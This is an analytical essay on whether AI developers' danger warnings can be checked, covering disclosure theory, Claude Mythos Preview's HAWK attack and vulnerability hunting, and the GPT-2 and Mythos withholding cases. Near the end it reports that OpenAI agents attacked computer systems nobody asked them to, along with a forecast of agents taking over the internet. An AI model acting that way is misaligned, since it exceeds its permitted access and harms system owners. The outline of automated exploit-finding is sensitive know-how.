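System cards also contain numbers, and a false number is riskier than a vague adjective. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, modelled a speaker who can use both cheap talk, which is free, and messages that are costly to falsify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most theory about direct communication deals either with cheap talk or with information that can be hidden but not falsified. Grossman and Milgrom both studied the second case in 1981.

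In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. A truth-in-advertising law or a product demonstration stops him from misreporting them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so he does best to report everything that matters. For example, suppose three developers have models worth 100, 70 and 40, and each can prove its model's value. If all three stay silent, investors value each model at the average, 70. The best developer therefore publishes its results to get 100. The average of the other two is now 55, so the middle developer publishes as well. Investors can then infer that the one remaining model is worth 40, even if its developer stays silent.

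Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) also considers warranties, which help when buyers cannot inspect a product before paying. A warranty is informative because a seller of bad goods would have to pay out on it. The penalty of 50 in the example above works like a warranty on a danger claim. Developers do not offer such warranties, and a buyer who finds a model less dangerous than its system card suggested has little basis for asking for a refund.

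This argument requires readers to know when a seller is hiding something, as Milgrom acknowledged. If it fully described the AI industry, developers would publish all their test results, and readers could treat any gap as bad news. But if some developers never ran a test, others can withhold a poor result and readers can't tell the difference. Sellers in many markets disclose less than the theory predicts, and why they do so is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

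In a second version of Milgrom's model, which is closer to a product launch, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item he has seen. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra fits the salesman's part well, with its perfect hacking score at the top and the weaker one near the end. The buyer's part requires readers who assume that whatever the opening leaves out is less impressive. Some security professionals probably do, but a casual reader who stops at the 100% score will think the model is much more skilled than they would if they made that assumption, and may find that either impressive or frightening.

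### HAWK, an attack that outsiders could run

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published a finding that outsiders could check unusually well. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use such schemes to confirm that a message or a website is genuine, and HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. No product used HAWK yet. It had survived two rounds of expert review and was one of nine candidates in the third round of a selection process at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

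HAWK's security depends on a puzzle about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The designers disguised a very orderly lattice, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's strength in bits. They had no symmetry that worked against HAWK itself, but the model found one.

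The result was serious for HAWK but did not threaten anyone's data. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack reduces the work needed to break one proposed version from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, and a stronger one from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Both are still far beyond any computer. But the designers had also published a small practice version, HAWK-256, for people to attack. The expected work for that version fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, which made a real attack possible.

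Anthropic released the code for the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), it should take about three hours and 42 minutes to run on a 96-core server. A sceptic can generate a fresh HAWK-256 key, give the program only the public half, and wait for it to produce a substitute for the secret half. The program then signs a message with the substitute, and NIST's reference software accepts or rejects the signature. A fake attack would fail this test the same day, so *q* in the worked example is close to 1.

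HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. They could have repaired HAWK, for instance by doubling its key size, but its appeal was its efficiency and the repair would have made it uncompetitive. The checking took longer than the one-day turnaround suggests, because Anthropic had shared the attack with them in June. Even so, their confirmation is better evidence than any statement from Anthropic could be, because they had spent years on HAWK and gained nothing by agreeing that it was weaker than they had hoped. Their position was much closer to that of the criminal arguing for stronger prosecutors than a developer's is when it describes its own model.

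Running the code shows that the attack works, but not how much of it the model found by itself. Readers rely on Anthropic's account for that, in which Mythos Preview worked for about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. A company could in principle hire cryptographers and credit their work to its model. There is no sign that this happened here, and Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, was impressed by the model's contribution.

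Ducas was more cautious about how exceptional the contribution was. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports his view that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Daan van Gent, whose earlier proof had opened the way, thought that only one modest step had been missing. The security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), summarising the discussion on NIST's mailing list, describes a weaker attack that another researcher produced with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in a draft dated 17 July. The GPT-5.6 attack supports the general claim that AI models can now do this kind of research, but it undermines an investor's inference that Anthropic had an ability its rivals lacked. Much of the commercial value of a danger finding would come from that kind of inference.

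Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so outsiders could not have repeated its search, but they could still test what it produced. A developer can therefore keep a dangerous model away from the public and still make some of its claims about that model easy to check, as long as outsiders can test the output without using the model.

### From runnable code to unpublished biology tests

The same announcement contained a claim that was much harder to verify. Mythos Preview had also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The full cipher scrambles data in ten rounds, and the weakened form uses seven. Anthropic says the new method is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. But the attack still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under the same key, so nobody can run it in full. Outsiders can study the paper and test parts of the attack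 separately. The model found the method in a week, but Anthropic's own researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Public benchmarks offer another way to check a developer's claims. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of code-breaking tasks that other researchers can use. Outsiders can rerun the test to check a developer's score if the model is available and doesn't refuse the tasks. Otherwise, they have little more than the developer's word.

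The table ranks these findings, and some from earlier sections, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Finding | What outsiders can do | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 attack | Run the code on a new key in an afternoon | How much of the work the model did |
| CryptanalysisBench score for a model on sale | Repeat the test | Whether the model had seen similar problems in training |
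| Attack on seven-round AES | Study the proof and test its parts over several weeks | The speed of the full attack, and how much the model did |
| AISI's Zero Energy result | Read the report of a government evaluator | AISI's skill and independence, and the realism of its network |
| OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra on recent software flaws | Compare it with results from evaluators who had special access | OpenAI's choice of test and its scoring |
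| Biological test results that a developer keeps private | Almost nothing | The tests, the scores and the conclusion |

How easily outsiders can check a finding has little to do with how much harm it describes. HAWK was a scheme that nobody used, and its failure hurt no one. A model that could help people make a biological weapon would be among the worst dangers a developer could report, but there are good reasons to keep the evidence secret, since publishing the questions and the model's best answers might help someone build the weapon. If a developer announces only that private tests revealed dangerous biological skill, or that it could not rule this out, *q* is near zero, and a developer with a weak model could make the same announcement at little risk. Readers can judge such an announcement only by the developer's reputation and what they can infer from its other findings.

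A developer's silence is also hard to interpret, because different audiences would draw opposite conclusions from it. An investor who sees biological skill as a sign of power might assume that an unpublished result was disappointing, while a regulator who worries about weapons might assume that it was alarming. Milgrom's argument depends on everyone agreeing about which results the seller would want to hide, and they don't agree when the results concern dangerous capabilities. The developer might also have kept the results private purely for safety, in which case neither inference would be right.

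An independent evaluator could make a biological finding about as credible as AISI's Zero Energy result by examining the tests in confidence and publishing only a verdict. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, and Dranove and Jin ask whether certifiers' reports in general are necessarily accurate and unbiased. Even a government institute would need enough access to the model and the test data to detect whether a developer had exaggerated or understated the danger.

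## Withholding a model: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

When a developer withholds a model rather than just some test results, outsiders may wait months to learn whether the developer's claims about it were true. The two best-known cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 in full, and Anthropic put a close relative of Mythos Preview on general sale, so outsiders have since been able to check much of what the companies claimed.

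### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a sentence or two of text for several paragraphs in the same style. In its best-known sample, which OpenAI said took ten tries, the model wrote a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news, impersonation and mass-produced spam.

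The headlines were blunter than OpenAI's own post. In an article about Mythos, Low (2026) recalls Slate's headline that OpenAI considered its algorithm "too dangerous to release". In the post, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. Many researchers were still annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce.

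OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, watching for misuse in between and sharing the unreleased versions with a few outside research groups. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of it, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though its partners found some grounds for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. But the version released in August scored 6.72, so withholding the full model protected readers from very little. It is hard to know how much harm the staged release prevented,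 but it was probably not much, since propagandists could have used the Brown copy from August and there was no sign that they did.

GPT-2 was powerful, even though the feared misuse didn't appear. Without special training, it set records on seven of eight standard tests of language modelling, and OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT by extending the same approach. Someone who concluded from the warning that OpenAI had found something important would have been right. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so withholding the model lost it no revenue, and it lost mainly goodwill among researchers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, but there is no evidence that the warning contributed to the decision, and Microsoft could judge the research for itself.

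### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

Anthropic already had a large business when it withheld Mythos Preview. Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March, after Anthropic accidentally left draft blog posts publicly accessible. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's official announcement on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

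*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search for vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy judge whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

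The researchers also had the models write exploits for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete exploit by morning.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this, and that the skill came from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic itself was thus asserting something very close to the first premise of the criti-hype argument, that a danger finding implies general power. The announcement made the same connection and followed it with charts showing Mythos Preview with the highest scores of any model on several programming tests.

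Readers could check almost none of this on the day. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities still had no fix, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and practically nobody could later write a different document that produces the same code. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the software's maker, so that readers could confirm it had the report in April. A bluff would have been risky, but nobody could have exposed it for months.

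### Who got access and who paid

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model, and Anthropic later added more. Members were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

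Anthropic paid for most of this at first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated, about five times the price of Opus.

These terms resemble a free trial for some of the world's largest buyers of software. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, who thought the project would be well received by chief security officers. But a purely defensive programme would have needed many of the same members, because companies like Microsoft, Apple and Google make the software that most people depend on. The membership is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic was seeking customers.

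### Khlaaf on false positives

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was an early sceptic. In remarks that the institute reposted as *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated tools. Older tools produce many false positives, or reports of flaws that don't exist, so a claim of "thousands of vulnerabilities" means little until someone has checked a good sample. She added that withholding the model stopped experts from testing the claims independently.

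She was largely right on the April evidence. Anthropic's outside reviewers had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but that figure does not measure the share of reports that were false. The only comparison with older tools was anecdotal. For example, the model had found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

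Anthropic supplied a rate on 22 May, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, and 62.4% to be real flaws of high or critical severity. A false alarm rate of about one in ten is good for a tool of this kind, but more than a third of the findings checked were either false or below high severity.

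The software's maintainers were harsher. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings roughly five months after the launch. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Among the flaws for which the ledger gave both ratings, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

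Garrity also found 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's latest true-positive rate of 91.4%. This is weaker evidence than the gap in severity ratings, because about 2,100 other findings were still waiting for a fix, and some of the withdrawn ones may have been ordinary bugs that a project did not count as security problems. The gap in severity ratings suggests that Anthropic's headline count was inflated.

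Khlaaf's complaint about independent testing has also lost some of its force. AISI had access to the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks unaided. That version failed AISI's second simulated network, an industrial site called Cooling Tower. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Glasswing members had received the newer version in April, so AISI's first results understated the capabilities of the model they were using. Independent academics, however, still could not test the model freely.

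### Marcus and the cheaper models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, responded the day after the announcement with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had made the test unrealistically easy, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

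He was right about the Firefox test, which left out the sandbox, a layer of protection that confines an attack to one part of the computer. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that nearly all the model's successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's makers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, full success fell from 72% of attempts to 4.4%. But the criticism does not cover another browser exploit that Carlini and colleagues describe, in which the model combined four flaws and escaped the sandboxes.

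The argument about cheaper models comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

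This task was much easier than Mythos Preview's because AISLE had already done the searching. Its prompt for the OpenBSD flaw even told the models to consider what happens when a certain counter wraps around, which is central to the flaw. The models were also poor at recognising safe code. When AISLE showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one correctly judged it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. Fort published these results himself and acknowledged that his experiments do not show that open models could find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

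A second security company, Semgrep, tried something closer to Anthropic's procedure. As a former penetration tester recounts in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Cheaper models can often explain a flaw once somebody points to it, but Marcus and others claimed too much when they cited AISLE's experiment as a reproduction of Anthropic's results.

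The sceptics have better evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had it scanned with Mythos Preview and got one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. He called the model's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". After he fixed that flaw, AISLE scanned the new version and found six more. AISLE's system, built around other models, clearly did better on curl, but curl is unusually well tested, so this proves little about other programs. The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and saying it was simply untrue that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. Schneier advises AISLE, which is a reason to look at the wider evidence before accepting such a sweeping claim.

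### Epoch AI's review

On 11 June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published the most careful outside assessment, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which partly supported each side. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributed the disagreement to some people having compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and to several older benchmarks having become so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

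Anthropic had supported two of the tests behind the jump, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which is a mild reason for caution, but AISI's results point in the same direction. In February, AISI had estimated that its measure of AI cyber ability was doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that pace. Marcus's description of the model as an incremental improvement doesn't fit these figures well.

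Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million of free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, although Garrity's later figures on severity cast some doubt on its judgement of which flaws mattered.

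Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the model's effect from that of spending. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put them at about 25 a month during 2025. The monthly figure rose to about 65 in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 and a new search system, and to 423 in April, with 271 of those due to Mythos Preview. The second increase was much larger than the first, so the model probably contributed a good deal, unless Mozilla also searched much more in April.

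The best-supported claim about Claude Mythos Preview is that it was skilled at building exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes this skill as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the restricted release. Most of the publicity concerned the thousands of vulnerabilities the model found, which were weaker evidence that it could do anything new.

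### The June release and its timing

On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave a related model, Claude Mythos 5, to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. When a user of Fable 5 makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that at least 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

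After the release, outsiders could test the first premise by trying the model on ordinary work. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index of general ability, four points ahead of the next-best model, Opus 4.8. The computer scientist Cal Newport had suggested in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, but that suspicion has not held up. A customer who inferred in April that a model so good at hacking would also be good at other work would have been right, at least about the ranking.

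Marcus saw the release as proof that the warning had been a sales tactic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he noted that the model stopped being too dangerous just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. He pointed out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement later worked at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and accused them of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release".

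Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had suitable safeguards, and in June it still kept the version with fewer restrictions from the public, so it did not simply reverse itself. This makes the comparison with GPT-2 loose, since OpenAI eventually published the same model it had withheld, with nothing to prevent misuse.

The timing still deserves some suspicion. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later, just over a week after confidentially filing for a share offering. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. That may well be true, since companies often finish such work shortly before a launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards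 improved that quickly or Anthropic lowered its standard.

### Too few computers

Some observers thought Anthropic could not have sold Mythos Preview widely in April. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared the concern about misuse but thought Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to many customers.

Anthropic's own leaked draft supports him. According to The Information, it described the model as very expensive to run and said Anthropic would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic's servers were already struggling to keep up with demand for its existing products. Fable 5 later cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than the planned price of Mythos Preview. A lower price is what one would expect if the model had become cheaper to run, though it does not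 prove that it had.

A shortage of computers cannot fully explain why Anthropic withheld the model. By June the company could evidently supply a model of this class to the public, but it still blocked the hacking functions and reserved Mythos 5 for selected users. These restrictions cost it some sales and annoyed customers whose harmless requests the filters stopped, so it would have had no reason to keep them if capacity had been the only problem. In April the shortage and concern about misuse probably both played a part, and the public evidence does not show whether Anthropic would have withheld the model with enough computers.

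### What Anthropic gave up

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the main argument against the marketing explanation. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, published a few days after the announcement, he argued that withholding the model was very expensive for Anthropic. The company's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and he thought Mythos could push it into the hundreds of billions. A company giving up that much money would presumably have a serious reason.

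*Against credulous AI hype* objects that Wiblin never explained where his figure came from. It also suggests that the model may not have been ready, in which case Anthropic was building excitement for a product it could not yet sell. A commenter on the essay replied that businesses don't usually advertise a product by calling it extremely dangerous and listing their own mistakes in making it. The commenter has a fair point about ordinary businesses, but assumes that customers in this market treat danger as a defect, which is the point in dispute.

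Wiblin's figure is probably far too high. Anthropic withheld the model for 63 days, so even if a general release had instantly doubled its revenue, the delay would have cost it about $5 billion in sales (63/365 of its $30 billion annual revenue). To reach an annual rate of $200 billion, its revenue would have had to grow nearly sevenfold overnight, when its servers were already overloaded. Some customers who could not buy Mythos Preview will have bought Opus instead or waited for Fable 5, which reduces the loss further. The $100 million in credits was worth little more than one day's revenue.

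Wiblin has since become more cautious in his claims about the model. He now thinks there is a "50/50" chance that people overstated its hacking abilities, and says he would no longer write that it could break into "almost any computer on Earth". He also thinks that a wide release with very strict safeguards would probably have been safe. If so, the cost of withholding was what Anthropic could have earned by selling something like Fable 5 two months earlier, and that amount depends mostly on how many computers it had.

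Withholding the model also brought Anthropic much attention and closer relations with dozens of large companies. Low believes that "nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding", and notes that Anthropic was the talk of an AI conference in San Francisco in the week of the announcement. Marcus adds that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply. But its revenue had more than tripled before anyone outside the company had heard the warning, and the strongest model on the market would have attracted customers and investors anyway. The advantage of having a unique model was also small, because OpenAI was already preparing a similar model for its own restricted release, as Axios reported on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

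Anthropic therefore probably lost so little by withholding Mythos Preview that even a modest gain in reputation would have made up for it. The history of the release cannot show whether the warning improved Anthropic's reputation more than the model's quality alone would have.

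## How share prices moved after AI danger warnings

Investors risk money on what they believe, so share prices might show whether a danger warning makes people think more highly of the developer that issued it. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or in September, when OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating. So most of the evidence comes from companies that supply AI developers, compete with them or sell protection against hackers. Their shares can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with what investors think of the developer.

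### How an event study works

On any given day most shares move partly because the whole market moves. Economists use an event study to remove that part. They first look at trading before the event to learn how a share normally behaves, then calculate its abnormal return, the part of the price change that the market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its usual daily return when the market is flat.

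Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, fell on Monday 14 September 2026 after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. 刘 (2026), in *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*, a market report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, puts the fall at 3.36%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48%. If Nvidia's β is 1.8 and its α is zero, the market's fall accounts for 1.8 × 0.48 = 0.86 points of Nvidia's fall, and the abnormal return is −3.36 + 0.86 = −2.5%. Because the market barely moved, changing β makes little difference; a β of 1.2 would give −2.8% and a β of 2.4 would give −2.2%.

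An abnormal return of −2.5% may be ordinary noise. If Nvidia's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2% (an invented but reasonable figure), the share has an unexplained move of at least 2.5%, up or down, on about one day in five. Researchers therefore average over many events, which cancels much of the noise. At that standard deviation, they would need about 32 separate warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1%.

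Researchers also have to choose how many days of price changes to count. A short window misses early and late reactions, while a long one includes unrelated news. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had tried it. News can also leak. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions that a betting market on the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5 began to move four days early.

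### What event studies of AI news have found

Investors seem to respond to more capable models. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's shares had followed growth in paid use of AI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models. When a leading developer released a model, the shares that had followed this growth most closely beat those that had followed it least by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. Less advanced releases had a smaller effect.

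The effect of a danger finding on share prices is hard to isolate because developers usually publish system cards on the day they release the model. If a developer's shares rose that day, investors might have liked the model and ignored the card.

Investors also care about what a new model implies for particular businesses. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares R1's release with that of Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Both models were close to the best available, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% around each release. But DeepSeek said it had trained R1 very cheaply, which suggested that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%. Kimi K3 cost customers nearly as much as its leading rivals. Nvidia fell only 4.6% after its release, while two Chinese companies that sell competing models,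 Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga warns that both periods contained other important news and did not adjust the figures for market movements, although a 1.5% fall in the market is far too small to explain Zhipu's loss.

The July case suggests an indirect test for an advertising effect. If a danger finding convinces investors that one developer has moved ahead, shares in companies that sell competing models should fall. The test works best for companies that do little besides sell models. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares fell only about 1% after Kimi K3.

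Attention alone is a poor measure of how news affects share prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied trading around three pieces of news about AI agents early in 2026. Around the 24 February news, trading in shares of business services companies roughly doubled, as did trading in the comparison group. Much of the extra attention did not lead to large price falls.

In *Stock Reactions to Cybersecurity Product Introductions*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 launches by American companies between 2021 and 2024 and found that the average share-price reaction was slightly negative. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that investors reward a company for announcing that its product is powerful, even when it does so directly rather than through a danger warning.

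None of these studies measured the effect of danger warnings. The closest thing to a test was in September 2026, when a prominent warning reached investors over a weekend, so they could not trade on it until markets reopened.

### Amodei's essay and the sell-off of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

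The essay was a forecast about the whole industry, not a finding about an Anthropic model, and its main example of misbehaviour came from a competitor's product. Amodei also proposed a remedy that could cost AI companies money. He wanted outside evaluators placed inside every leading developer, then an agreement among companies in democracies to limit progress, and then an international agreement. He immediately committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators. He said he did not want to halt training and expected progress to still seem fast.

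Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, soon agreed that a slowdown was needed. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would probably put off going public until 2027. Investors had several pieces of news to absorb by Monday morning.

The main index of semiconductor shares fell 5.86% in a day, according to 정 (2026), *AI 속도조절론에 뉴욕증시 희비 갈려⋯반도체 ↓ 보안주 ↑*, a Korean report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Intel lost 5.6%, and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports a 6% fall for ASML, a Dutch maker of machines for chip factories. Coherent, which supplies optical parts for data centres, lost 12.5%.

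Security companies rose even more. CrowdStrike gained 13.9% to close at a record high, and Palo Alto Networks gained 13.1%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge Monday as chip names take a beating* (2026) lists Zscaler as the day's biggest gainer, at 16.8%. A fund of software and security shares beat a fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points, the largest one-day gap on record.

Shares in ordinary software companies also rose. Intuit, which makes tax software, gained 5.5%, and Autodesk, which makes design software, gained 7.8% (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Both had fallen earlier on fears that AI would take their business. Results were mixed among the large companies that run data centres and build their own models. On Monday morning, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6% (Roytburg,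 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*).

### Danger, power or lower spending

Amodei told investors that AI was more powerful than they might have thought, that it was more dangerous, and that developers should slow down. The table shows how each message might have been expected to affect share prices on its own.

| Shares | Move on 14 September | AI is more powerful | AI is more dangerous | Progress and spending will slow |
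|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Index down 5.9% | Up | Unclear | Down |
| Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up 1.4% to 2% in the morning | Up | Unclear | Up |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike up 13.9% | Down, if AI replaces their products | Up | Up, if AI competitors arrive later |
| Other software companies | Intuit up 5.5% | Down | Unclear | Up |

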